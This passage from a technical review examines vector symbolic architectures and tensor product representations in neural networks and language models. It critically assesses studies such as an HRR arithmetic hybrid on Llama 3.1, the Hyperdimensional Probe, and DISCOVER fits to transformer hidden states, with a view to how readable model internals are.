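A network can also learn its own symbols, with added penalties to keep them in a suitable form. Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*. In multiple instance learning, a scan counts as positive if and only if at least one region of it is positive. Many neural networks can break this rule, for example by treating healthy tissue as evidence against a tumour elsewhere.

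An encoder first learns to turn each patch of the image into a vector from which a decoder can rebuild the patch. Three penalties push the vector's average entry towards 0, its average absolute entry towards 1/2 and its length towards √d/2, as HLB requires. A clustering algorithm then groups these vectors, and the program replaces each one with the centre of its group, using the centres as a codebook. A classifier then learns a set of "concept" vectors and compares them with the codebook entries.

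The penalties apply to each vector separately, so they do not make different vectors nearly orthogonal. Two vectors could satisfy all three perfectly and still have a similarity of 0.99. The paper's argument that the classifier can tell present concepts from absent ones depends on near-orthogonality, which the penalties don't guarantee.

The codebook helps an inspector more. On eight standard datasets, the best versions had only three to ten entries. The classifier receives only these entries, so someone who knows which entry represents each patch knows the classifier's entire input. The drawback is that the encoder and codebook are fixed before the classifier starts to learn, so its mistakes cannot be used to improve them.

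The system was more accurate than CausalMIL, an earlier method that follows the rule, on five of six sets of medical images and equally accurate on the sixth. It was more accurate than DSMIL, a network that does not have to follow the rule, on three sets and less accurate on the other three. On brain tumours, it scored 90.6 percent and DSMIL scored 99.7 percent.

Dhrubo and colleagues checked each concept by looking at the 25 patches that best matched it. They could generally see a theme, although similar patches appeared under several concepts. As with a sparse autoencoder, people have to name these concepts after training, and looking at examples doesn't measure whether the names are right.

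The classifier may also not follow the rule it was designed to follow. According to the paper's text, it finds the best-matching patch for each concept, then bases its decision on the concept with the weakest match. Two patches that match different concepts could therefore make a scan positive when neither would do so alone, which would break the rule. The system did pass a published set of tests for such violations.

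### What fixed codebooks cost

Training often moves the vectors for similar things closer together, because what a network learns about one helps with the other. This makes the vectors harder to tell apart. A fixed codebook prevents this, but the network has to learn every useful similarity elsewhere.

In the one direct comparison among these studies, fixing the codebook lowered accuracy little, if at all. Ganesan and colleagues trained the same networks with fixed and with learned label vectors on Wiki10-31K and measured the share of the top five labels that were correct. The smallest network scored 55.1 percent with fixed vectors and 53.5 percent with learned ones, and in the larger networks the difference was at most 0.3 points. Ganesan and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network can adapt to whatever vectors it is given. That is plausible for labels at the output, but a codebook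 inside a network might restrict it more, because later layers would also have to work with those vectors.

Training could also change the binding operation. Alam, Oberle and colleagues note that most VSAs bind vectors with a fixed grid of weights. They add that a network could in principle learn this grid, but the learned version might not keep the properties that make unbinding possible.

A fixed codebook does not stop later layers from using content that no query reveals, as with the parcel robot's record. Replacing each vector with its nearest codebook entry, as in the medical system, prevents this. But the chosen entry changes abruptly, so it is hard to work out how to adjust the layers before it. Adding penalties is easier, but they guarantee only the properties they measure.

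The evidence on trainable VSA layers comes from a small group of researchers. Edward Raff, Tim Oates and James Holt co-wrote all four papers on HRR output layers, the Hrrformer, HLB and the medical system.

### The record in language modelling

No VSA-based language model appears to have been tested at anything close to the scale of current transformers. The Hrrformer was tested only on classification tasks, and it could not predict text without changes because β includes later tokens.

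The closest published test is much smaller. In *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations*, Yeung, Zou and colleagues (2024) replaced each number in a Fourier HRR vector with a small matrix. Binding multiplies the matrices, so the order of binding matters and nested records can be encoded without shuffling. They used this binding in place of attention in a transformer and trained it to predict the next word.

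The models were compared on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. On WikiText-2, about two million words from Wikipedia, the best versions reduced perplexity from 29.2 to 27.5. On Penn Treebank, about one million words, the best version reduced it from 94.8 to 91.5. The two kinds of model had similar numbers of weights, and each result is an average of five runs. This is good evidence that the change does no harm in a small model, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of current language models, which train on trillions of words.

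We can learn little about readability from this result, partly because the new layer is so close to ordinary attention. In the basic design, the code for each position puts the token there in its own row of a matrix, so the tokens never overlap and don't need to be unbound. The design also lets the matrices stop being pure rotations during training. This makes the model more flexible, but the usual way of unbinding is then no longer exact. Yeung, Zou and colleagues decoded nested records made from random vectors, but they did not test whether words or their roles could be recovered from the trained language model's vectors.

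## Attaching a vector symbolic layer to a language model

Researchers can combine a VSA with a language model using fewer resources if they leave a trained transformer as it is and connect the VSA to its hidden states. A hybrid system from the University of Waterloo reads an arithmetic problem from a hidden state, solves it with ordinary code and feeds the answer back into the model. The Hyperdimensional Probe reads hidden states but feeds nothing back. Both produce records with named symbols, but those records may describe the transformer or only the part that the researchers added.

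### One multiplication, step by step

In *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025) built the hybrid on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Just before layer 17, a linear encoder (a single grid of weights) turns the latest token's hidden state into an HRR vector of 2,048 numbers. The encoder learns from questions whose correct records are known.

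Suppose the question is "What is 932 times 152 mod 1000?", which asks for the last three digits of the product. The encoder should produce

x = first ⊗ (hundreds ⊗ 9 + tens ⊗ 3 + ones ⊗ 2) + second ⊗ (hundreds ⊗ 1 + tens ⊗ 5 + ones ⊗ 2) + type ⊗ multiplication.

The record leaves out the 1000 because every multiplication problem uses it. The system then works as follows:

1. It unbinds "type" and compares the result with eight known problem types. The best match should be "multiplication".
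2. It unbinds "first" and then "hundreds" to get 9, and finds the other five digits in the same way.
3. A hand-written Python function multiplies 932 by 152 to get 141,664, and keeps 664. (The paper prints 816, which is a slip.)
4. The system encodes 664 as a new HRR vector, and a linear decoder turns this into 4,096 numbers. The new hidden state is half the decoder's output and half the original hidden state.
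5. The remaining layers process this mixture as usual. The model should then output "664", which is a single token in its vocabulary.

The decoder needs two rounds of training. In the first, it learns to rebuild hidden states from the encoder's records. At layer 17 these states normally represent the question, so inserting an answer in the same form can disrupt the later layers. The second round therefore adjusts the decoder until the whole model outputs the right token.

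The system intervenes only if the best match for the problem type scores above 0.8. For "What is 920 mod 895?", "modulo" scored 1.03 and no other type scored above 0.07. The scores are dot products, so they can exceed 1. A question about integer division, which was not in the training data, scored only 0.57 for "modulo", so the system did not intervene.

### How well the hybrid did

Dhanraj's master's thesis, *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (2026), gives later results for the same method. The table shows accuracy in percent, and all columns except the last come from the 2025 paper. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers used a method called LoRA to train added weights on the same problems.

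| Problem | Plain model | Step-by-step prompting | Fine-tuned | Hybrid | Hybrid, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 57.0 | 74.0 | 18.3 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Multiplication | 0.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 | 97.5 | 95.6 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.8 | 94.0 | 89.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Least common multiple | 2.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Square modulo a number | 3.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 | 65.3 | 58.9 |
| Bitwise AND | 2.0 | 3.0 | 20.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
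| Bitwise XOR | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 97.3 | 99.4 |
| Bitwise OR | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 86.9 | 97.6 |
| Addition (not in training) | 100.0 | 77.0 | 1.0 | 99.7 | 98.2 |
| Integer division (not in training) | 99.0 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 98.1 | 97.4 |

The last two rows test whether the hybrid interferes with problems it has no function for. It probably intervened in a few additions by mistake, since otherwise it should have matched the plain model's 100 percent. Dhanraj also tried questions about philosophy, history and other non-mathematical subjects, and none reached the threshold.

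In the 2025 paper, the encoder got 1.5 percent of hundreds digits wrong, 2.0 percent of tens and 1.0 percent of ones. It must have written the wrong digits into the record, because crosstalk can't explain these errors. The record is a sum of only seven bound terms in 2,048 dimensions, and each reading chooses among ten digits, so by the capacity formula the system would practically never misread a correct record.

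Misread digits don't fully explain the low score on squares either. In the thesis, digit errors fell to between 0.5 and 1.2 percent, yet the score on squares also fell, from 65.3 to 58.9 percent. Dhanraj suggests a single intervention may not be enough to steer the model through a two-step problem. But the same method reached 83 percent on squares with Llama 3.2 1B, which is about an eighth of the size, so the difficulty may be specific to the larger model or to the layer chosen.

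The conference version of the paper, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025), reports that the hybrid solved 15.4 times more problems than step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning. This figure averages the ratios for the eight trained problem types, which gives great weight to the types where a competing method scored close to zero. Averaging the thesis scores before comparing them gives 90.4 percent for the hybrid, 30.8 percent for step-by-step prompting and 20.7 percent for fine-tuning, which means the hybrid solved about three times as many problems as step-by-step prompting and a little over four times as many as fine-tuning.

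### What the gain shows

The Python function does all the arithmetic, so the score of 97.5 percent measures how often the encoder read the question correctly and the decoder got the answer through to the output, not whether a neural network has learned to multiply. The result is still informative, because it was not obvious that a linear map could recover six digits and an operation from one hidden state, or that a model would output an answer inserted halfway through its layers.

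The comparison is lopsided because none of the other methods had a calculator. The fine-tuned model had to learn the arithmetic in one pass through the examples. Step-by-step prompting only told the model to explain its reasoning and, unlike the prompts for the plain model, included no worked examples. With this prompt, the model often got simple things wrong, such as when it wrote that 601 has one ten and concluded that 601 plus 106 is 717. In other cases it kept adding zeros in higher and higher place values and never reached an answer.

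Ordinary tool calling would be a fairer baseline. The model would write a request such as "multiply 932 by 152 and keep the last three digits" in a fixed format, and a program would run the calculation and add the result to the text. This uses the same supplied code as the hybrid but needs no encoder or decoder. If tool calling did as well, most of the hybrid's gain would come from having a calculator. For questions in a fixed format, a short program could copy the numbers from the prompt without misreading any digits.

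A tool call is also easier to inspect because it shows the operation and the numbers in plain text, exactly as the function receives them. The inspector doesn't need a codebook and can see at once if the model has copied a number wrongly.

The hybrid has two possible advantages. It adds no tokens to the text, so it takes little extra time. It might also be able to use a number that the model has worked out but not written down, which would be valuable if models come to do more of their reasoning outside the text. The arithmetic experiments don't test this ability, because the numbers in each record also appear in the question.

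Dhayalkar distinguishes systems that pass structured reasoning to external modules from systems that encode roles and fillers directly in their vectors, and argues that a VSA describes the second kind more naturally. The hybrid falls between the two because it stores the problem in a hypervector but solves it in Python. Dhanraj notes that simulated neurons could do the arithmetic instead, but chose Python because it is simpler and more transparent.

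### Extensions in the thesis

The linear encoder reads only the latest token, so the language model must already have gathered the whole problem there. Dhanraj replaced it with a small transformer that reads the hidden states of all the tokens. With only 1,000 examples and several wordings for each type of problem, the hybrid averaged 93.1 percent with the new encoder, 53.6 percent with the linear one and 30.7 percent with no intervention. The linear encoder misread an average of 0.59 digits out of every three, compared with 0.032 for the new one. Scores such as 8.3 percent, or one in twelve, suggest that the test was small, but the difference between the encoders is large. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026) reports that the new encoder also handles longer inputs much better, in tests with four-digit and six-digit numbers.

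The new encoder worked best at layer 2, where the model has done little processing. The encoder can collect the numbers from separate tokens by itself, so its success is weaker evidence of how the language model represents the problem.

The thesis also describes three experiments beyond arithmetic, which Dhanraj calls preliminary. The first lets a text-only model answer questions about photographs. Other networks find the objects in a photograph and make a record for each one, with its label and shape as fillers. Llama then learns to query these records to answer questions such as whether the picture contains a tree. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its answers were scored against the output of the network that found the objects, so that network's mistakes didn't count as errors. A useful comparison would be to list the object labels in the prompt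 instead.

In the second experiment, a model had to steer an agent to a green square in an empty five-by-five room, using a hypervector that encoded what the agent could see. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for random choices among the three useful moves and a maximum of 0.955.

The third uses the game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. The program encodes each wrong guess as a nested record and feeds the sum of these records to the model so that the model can avoid repeating those guesses. After about 200 problems, this system earned more reward than the plain model. But the plain model had no record of its earlier guesses and no training on the game, so the improvement may have come from the training rather than the record.

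The records of guesses are also flawed because they encode trees without shuffling, so the two inner numbers share an address. As a result, (8 − 5) × (2 − 1), which equals 3, and (8 − 2) × (5 − 1), which equals 24, have exactly the same vector. A model that learned to avoid the wrong guess would also avoid the solution.

### The hybrid under the four conditions

The arithmetic hybrid's record meets the four conditions fairly well. It is readable because the designers fixed the roles, digits and problem types in advance. It is usually labelled correctly when the wording is familiar and the training data plentiful. It is also complete for the Python function, which receives only the decoded digits and problem type.

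The record doesn't fully account for the model's final answer, because half of the original hidden state passes straight through and later layers can still get information from earlier tokens. When the hybrid gets a square wrong, for example, the record and the function's result may both be correct while the model outputs something else. An inspector could catch this by comparing the function's result with the output.

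The scores also show that the model uses what the decoder inserts, since its multiplication score could hardly have risen from 0 to 97.5 percent otherwise. Editing the record would test this more directly. Changing its first digit from 9 to 8 makes the function return 464, so the model should output 464 even though the question still contains 932.

The conclusions we can draw about the transformer itself are much more limited. There are too many pairs of three-digit numbers for the encoder to have memorised them all, so its accuracy on new pairs is good evidence that the hidden state contains the digits and the problem type. Dhanraj argues that a linear map can only rearrange information that is already separable, and concludes that the model represents the two numbers and the operation separately.

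This doesn't show that the transformer binds digits to places by circular convolution, or by any other VSA operation. With fixed roles, the HRR record is just a weighted sum of vectors, one for each possible digit in each place. A linear encoder that can identify the digits can therefore produce the record, and could equally well produce six plain lists of digit scores. The researchers supplied the HRR format. (Whether transformers have a role and filler structure of their own is a separate question, which needs other tests.)

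The encoder's accuracy also doesn't show how the transformer uses the digits. The plain model got every multiplication wrong even though an encoder could read nearly all the digits from its hidden states. An inspector could therefore see a correct record of the question and still not know why the answer was wrong.

### A probe with a vocabulary

Bronzini and colleagues tested the Hyperdimensional Probe, which turns hidden states into MAP vectors, on six models, from GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, to Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion. The main task was to complete analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso". They removed the last word from each analogy, gave the rest to the model and trained the probe to produce

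denmark ⊗ krone + mexico ⊗ peso,

with every entry rounded to +1 or −1. The vectors have 4,096 entries.

This probe combines the upper half of the model's layers, whereas most probes read a single layer. It clusters the last token's hidden states from these layers into five groups and adds up the group averages. A network with 55 to 71 million weights then turns the sum into a hypervector. The researchers trained this network on 114,099 analogies, which they expanded to nearly 400,000 examples by methods such as swapping the words in each pair.

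On new examples in the same format, the output had an average similarity of 0.88 to the correct record and matched it in 93 percent of entries. Shuffled hidden states gave 0.5 and 75 percent, which makes these results less impressive. Adding two vectors of +1s and −1s leaves about half the entries at zero, and if rounding turns those into −1, a network that outputs only −1s would get the same scores as the shuffled baseline.

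For the main test, Bronzini and colleagues changed the wording to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". Unbinding "mexico" from the probe's output should give "peso". The probe's top answer was the missing word 83 percent of the time on average, ranging from 69 percent for GPT-2 to 89 percent for Llama 3.1. The models' own most likely next word was right only 35 percent of the time. Llama 4 Scout scored 8 percent on this measure, largely because its most likely next token was usually a blank space.

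The probe also did better than two other ways of reading the models. Turning the hidden states directly into next-word predictions gave the missing word 54 percent of the time. With sparse autoencoders, the word appeared among the labels of the ten most active features 46 percent of the time, and among those of the top hundred 82 percent. Unlike the probe, though, neither method was trained on the right answers.

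### Reading an answer or supplying it

The probe often found the right word when the model didn't predict it. For "king is to queen as son is to", OLMo-2 ranked a question mark as the most likely next token and "father" as the second, while the probe returned "son" and "daughter". In about half the analogies, the right word was not among Llama 4's top five predictions, but in 70 percent of those cases the probe recovered both that word and the one it was paired with. Bronzini and colleagues take this as evidence that the hidden state contains the right word even when the model doesn't output it.

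The probe might instead be supplying the word itself. The test used new wording but the same pairs of words as the training data, so the probe had already learned that "peso" goes with "Mexico" in questions about currency. It could detect the country and the type of question in the hidden state, then add the answer it learned in training. An inspector most needs the probe when the model is wrong, but the probe is least trustworthy then, because it was trained to give the correct answer regardless of what the model would have said.

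In two control tests by Bronzini and colleagues, the probe found the right word only 8 percent of the time from shuffled hidden states, and 10 percent of the time when the researchers unbound concepts unrelated to the question. These results show that the probe needs information from the hidden state, but a probe that supplied the answers from memory would also pass both tests. The researchers also found that in about 2 percent of readings, the probe returned a word that goes with the right key in a different kind of analogy, such as a country's language instead of its capital. That count can't detect memorised answers that happen to be right. A better test would withhold some word pairs from training.

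The probe also benefited from how the program chose which concept to unbind. The program tried several concepts from the question and kept the one whose result best matched the words in the analogy, including the missing word. An inspector who didn't know the missing word couldn't do this. The advantage may be small, because the program chose the obvious concept, such as "mexico", about 80 percent of the time.

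### Empty readings

In about 12 percent of analogies, the probe found no concept above its similarity threshold of 0.1. This rate varied greatly by type of analogy. The table gives the average rate for Llama 4 and OLMo-2 and each type's share of the original 114,099 analogies.

| Type of analogy | Example | Share of analogies (%) | Empty readings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word formation | agree, agreement | 30 | 1.0 |
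| Grammatical forms | seeing, saw | 27 | 1.9 |
| Facts | Euclid, Greek | 17 | 5.3 |
| Relations of meaning | Croatia, Croatian | 15 | 7.0 |
| Categories | limousine, car | 5 | 34.8 |
| Mathematics | 80, 160 | 6 | 89.5 |

Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the models have poorer representations for analogies that need abstract reasoning. However, the two types of analogy with by far the most empty readings were also the rarest in the probe's training data, so the probe may have been trained on too few examples of them. Numbers are especially hard for the probe because each one has its own random vector, so learning to recognise 98 doesn't help it recognise 99. The hybrid's encoder recovered numbers digit by digit from Llama 3.1 with few errors. That was a different task, but it suggests that an empty reading is poor evidence of an empty hidden state.

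### Looking for the cause of wrong answers

Bronzini and colleagues also trained probes on questions about Wikipedia passages. The target was a sum of the concepts in the question and answer, without binding. For Llama 3.1, the output was much less accurate than it was for analogies. Its similarity to the correct vector was 0.53, compared with 0.24 when the hidden states were shuffled.

They then compared the concepts that the probe found before and after Llama 3.1 wrote its answer. The similarity of these concepts to those in the question fell by 4.8 percent on average, and by 8.0 percent when the answer was wrong. One question was what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from. The correct answer was "solar energy and water", but the model wrote "water and heat". Before the model answered, the probe found "try", "produce", "hydrogen", "solar" and "water". Afterwards, it found "energy" but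 no longer found "hydrogen".

The paper suggests that Llama's errors may come from losing focus on the question, but the evidence is weak. The share of question concepts found afterwards had a correlation of only 0.2 with answer quality. GPT-2 showed a larger overall fall, of 13.7 percent, but no difference between its right and wrong answers. Without bindings, these records also can't show how the model related the concepts.

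### From display to control

The probe's output is readable, but the transformer does not use it. A two-way version comes closer to testing whether a model uses a record's content. Bronzini and colleagues trained a network to translate a hidden state into a vector representing a sentence's language, and then back into a hidden state. This gave them a direction in the model for each language, so they could subtract one language's direction and add another's.

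The edits often changed the language as intended, but the success rate ranged from 20 to 96 percent across language pairs. The edits could also change the content. For example, after a French phrase about being located in Utah, an edit towards Spanish produced a Spanish sentence about a village on the Costa del Sol.

This experiment did not use binding, because each record held only one language. A test of the algebra would change one filler in a bound record, for instance by replacing "mexico" with "japan" in mexico ⊗ peso, and put the result back into the model. If the model uses the relation the record describes, it should complete the analogy with "yen".

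## Whether transformers already hold role and filler structure

Edits of this kind can work in a transformer without a VSA. McCoy and colleagues moved words from one role to another in the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, and the model usually answered as if the sentence in its prompt had changed. Much of the case for VSAs depends on ordinary transformers having no readable symbolic structure. If training already produces such structure, a designer gains less by adding a VSA.

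### Fitting a tensor product to hidden states

The method, DISCOVER, tests whether a network's vectors are in effect tensor product representations (TPRs), even though nobody built them that way. The simplest example is a small recurrent network, which reads a list of up to six letters one at a time, compresses it into 64 numbers and then writes the letters in reverse. The method has four steps:

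1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles. For the list Q M Z, the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be first, second and third.
2. They give every filler and role a vector and compute W(Q ⊗ first + M ⊗ second + Z ⊗ third) + b. Here ⊗ is the outer product, and the grid of weights W and the constant b are the same for every list.
3. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the results come as close as possible to the network's own vectors for 50,000 lists.
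4. For new lists, they replace the network's vector with the computed one and count how often the rest of the network still writes the whole answer correctly.

The part of the network that read the list no longer contributes anything, so if the answers stay correct, the formula supplies everything the rest of the network needs.

Success depends on the choice of roles. The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends, such as "first from the left and third from the right", and kept at least 99.98 percent of answers correct in all ten networks. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, while counting only from the left did badly, which makes sense for a network that starts writing from the right. Identifying each position by the letters on either side did worse than counting from both ends, despite using 729 roles instead of 21, so extra adjustable numbers don't explain the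 good fits.

The formula also requires that, when positions are counted from the left, replacing an initial Q with V changes the vector in the same way whatever the other letters are. A neural network doesn't have to behave like that, but the two-ended roles also worked for three other small networks, two of them transformers. Across three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving letters), the average accuracy was never below 97.3 percent.

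### From full stops to entire prompts

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues began with the hidden state of the full stop, which comes after all the words and can gather information about them. They trained a separate decoder to rebuild the sentence from this hidden state, then gave the decoder the computed vector instead. They tested seven models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the roles of subject, verb and object were enough for perfect reconstruction in every model.

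With more complicated sentences, the decoder often did better with the computed vectors than with the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it rebuilt 96 percent of sentences from computed vectors and 71 percent from real ones. McCoy and colleagues argue that the model's vectors follow the formula only roughly and that the formula removes the noise. They take this as support for limitivism, Smolensky's view that neural networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. For an inspector, though, the relevant figure is 71 percent, because an inspector has only the hidden state. The formula starts from the correct sentence, so it can restore words that are hard to recover from the hidden state.

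These tests did not show whether the language models use the structure, because the researchers had trained the decoder themselves. They therefore examined GPT-OSS's own answers on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as yes/no questions. They fitted a formula for each of the model's 25 layers and replaced all the input's hidden states at once with the vectors the formulas produced, except for text that was the same in every prompt. The largest gap between the model's normal accuracy and its accuracy with these vectors was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

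Under the best role scheme, each token's hidden state represents that token and every earlier one. Each role combines the place of the represented word with the place of the current token. For example, the hidden state at "helped" in "The spy helped the poet" contains "spy" bound to the role (subject noun, verb). Schemes in which each hidden state represented only its own token did worse, so GPT-OSS appears to hold several bound pairs in one vector, as a VSA does.

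For 7 + −6 × 3, the formula adds up contributions from the separate digits and signs. Such a sum can't multiply two arbitrary numbers, so GPT-OSS still has to reason from the substituted vectors to the answer.

### Moving "polite" from object to subject

Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. It should answer "The economists stop the polite tourists". To make "polite" describe the economists instead, the researchers subtract one bound pair and add another:

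h′ = h − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective).

This changes every number in the hidden state h by a precise amount. The answer should now be "The polite economists stop the tourists", although the prompt still contains the original sentence.

One such change isn't enough, because the hidden states of other tokens also contain information about "polite". The role scheme implies the following edits, which the researchers have to make at every layer.

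| Hidden state at | Subtract | Add |
|---|---|---|
| economists | nothing | polite ⊗ (subject adjective, subject noun) |
| stopped | nothing | polite ⊗ (subject adjective, verb) |
| the (before "polite") | nothing | polite ⊗ (subject adjective, object article) |
| tourists | polite ⊗ (object adjective, object noun) | polite ⊗ (subject adjective, object noun) |
| full stop | polite ⊗ (object adjective, full stop) | polite ⊗ (subject adjective, full stop) |

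The hidden state at "polite" needs the most extensive change, because the token's own place is part of every role there.

Moving an adjective in this way produced the intended answer 98.0 percent of the time. Moving a relative clause, which takes many more edits, worked 95.8 percent of the time. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with an average success rate of 90.3 percent. For example, replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time.

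They also tried editing only the hidden state of the word being replaced or moved. This worked almost as well for replacing a word but much less well for moving one. Information about which word is present seems to stay mostly at its own token, while information about structure is spread over many tokens. An inspector who reads one hidden state at a time could therefore misjudge a sentence's structure.

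The edits might have changed only word order, not grammar. To check, the researchers compared two edits that both move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth. One starts with "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and the other with "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". If only word order mattered, each edit should work on the other sentence. Across eight comparisons, the edits worked at least 94 percent of the time on their own sentences. On each other's sentences, 12 of the 16 success rates were 7 percent or less. The remaining four, all for sentences with relative clauses, ranged from 38 to 61 percent, so word order probably plays some part there.

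### Shared parts or separate labels

A good fit doesn't prove that a model combines separate vectors for roles and fillers. It might have unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", like the separate primitives for Mary that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. DISCOVER can fit such a model too. If every filler and role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each outer product also has a single 1, in a different place for each pair. W can then map each pair to any vector.

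McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building a network with an unrelated random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted this network well but failed completely on pairs missing from its training data. It handled missing pairs on a network built from TPRs. The researchers then withheld pairs when fitting DISCOVER to the language models. If n pairs in an example are new and the model has no parts shared between pairs, the best strategy is to put the n leftover words in the empty places at random. This succeeds with probability 1/n!, which is 50 percent for two pairs and less than 1 percent for five.

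With five new pairs, the fits scored between 86 and 90 percent on full stops in Gemma, Llama and OLMo. With two new pairs in GPT-OSS, they scored 94 percent on syllogisms and 100 percent on the programming and language tasks, but only 43 percent on arithmetic. These scores come from the examples that the researchers used to tune the fits, but separate test examples gave the same pattern. Without a penalty for using many dimensions, the fits scored zero in the three full-stop models, presumably because they had given each pair its own vector. Because the score on new arithmetic pairs was low even with the penalty, the good fit on arithmetic may reflect a separate vector for each number in each position.

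The new pairs were new only to DISCOVER, since the language models had trained on enormous amounts of text. Neural networks often fail on combinations absent from their training data. A network trained on text where "hedgehog" appears only as a subject may make mistakes when the word is an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may create systematic vectors only for combinations that occur in the data. Systematic vectors therefore don't guarantee the systematic ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain.

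A transformer trained on the board game Othello sees only lists of moves, but linear probes can tell from its hidden states whether each of the 64 squares is empty or holds the current player's or the opponent's piece. The probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these with a role vector rₛ for each square, a filler vector f_c for each of the three states, and a linear map from the hidden state to a matrix B. The score for state c on square s is then rₛᵀBf_c. With 52-dimensional role vectors and two-dimensional filler vectors, this probe matched the linear probes' 99 percent accuracy with 57.5 percent as many parameters.

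Lee and colleagues also changed a square's state by editing B and converting the change back into a hidden state. The model's predicted moves then matched the new board almost perfectly. But edits with the ordinary linear probes worked just as well, so this doesn't show that the model itself separates squares from states. A probe with 64 numbers per square reproduces the linear probes almost exactly, but this doesn't show it either, because 64 numbers are enough to give each square its own independent entry, the same problem as before. The better evidence is that 52 numbers are enough and that the vectors for the squares, when plotted, reflect the rows and columns of the board.

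### One fit, several methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that TPR structure would explain why several standard ways of reading transformers work. They trained one formula per model on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formulas explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the sentence vectors of three embedding models (R² above 0.90), and more than 60 percent of the variation in the vectors for full stops in three language models (R² above 0.60).

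One of these methods is arithmetic on analogies. If a network's vectors are TPRs, changing the second number in a list from 1 to 5 always adds W((five − one) ⊗ second), whatever the other numbers are. So

vector(2 1 7) − vector(3 1 0) + vector(3 5 0) = vector(2 5 7).

Such equations held in small recurrent networks 99.2 percent of the time. Computing the change directly from the formula, without running the network on the second and third lists, worked at least as well.

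A linear probe for the subject of a sentence is a form of unbinding. Zhang and McCoy applied an approximate inverse of W, unbound the role "subject" and compared the result with each word's vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single weight matrix like that of a trained probe. The resulting probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and those for subject and object used the same word vectors. For activation patching, they computed the difference between two prompts from the formula instead of taking a hidden state from the second prompt. The effects across layers and tokens correlated with those of ordinary patching at above 0.999.

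These successes are weaker evidence for binding than they appear. A model with an unrelated vector for each role-filler pair would satisfy the same analogies, because the unchanged pairs would still cancel, and probes and patches could also work on it. Only tests with new pairs can distinguish such a model from one that binds roles to fillers. Zhang and McCoy report that their formulas passed an exploratory test of this kind.

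### Codes that unbinding cannot read

A linear probe can fail to recover the fillers even when a network combines them with roles by a TPR formula. Suppose a network stores two digits, a and b, as one number, 10a + b. This is a TPR with the numbers 10 and 1 as roles. The roles are multiples of each other, so no unbinding vector exists. Recovering 3 and 7 from 37 requires dividing by 10 and rounding down, and rounding isn't linear.

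Zhang and McCoy found a similar mismatch in two kinds of recurrent network. Linear probes could not fully recover the numbers at some positions, but the networks still gave the right answers when the researchers substituted vectors computed from the formula. They connect this with earlier evidence that recurrent networks store sequences in non-linear codes, and cite research that found some concepts in language models take up several dimensions instead of a single direction. TPRs can accommodate both findings, but an inspector can't assume that unbinding will work just because a TPR fits.

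### Attention as unbinding

DISCOVER describes finished hidden states but not how the network produces them. Dhayalkar proposes that attention does something close to a VSA's unbinding. In this interpretation, each key is a stored role, each value is its filler, the query is the role to look up, and the softmax weights determine how much of each filler attention retrieves.

If a query for the object in "cats chase dogs" scores 5 against the key for "dogs" and 0 against the other two keys, "dogs" gets 98.7 percent of the attention weight. If it scores only 1 against "dogs", that weight falls to 57.6 percent and the answer is a blend of all three words. Dhayalkar therefore expects the comparison to hold best when keys are nearly orthogonal and attention concentrates on a few tokens. Dhayalkar also attributes some failures of logic in language models, such as confusing one variable with another,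 to interference between roles.

The paper is a conceptual synthesis, not an experiment, and its comparison is loose. Ordinary attention works more like a lookup table with approximate matching. It stores each token's key and value separately instead of multiplying them, as a VSA or the Hrrformer would, so its memory grows with the text and it can look up one value without the crosstalk of a vector that holds many pairs.

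Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues report some experimental evidence in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) that GPT-2's layers compute and communicate by adding and binding nearly orthogonal vectors, and that these principles explain a significant part of its weights. They count multiplication by a suitable matrix as binding, as matrix-based VSAs do. But transformers multiply vectors by matrices at almost every step, so calling one of these steps binding is informative only if a reader can identify the role the matrix represents and reverse the multiplication.

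### Two meanings of "superposition"

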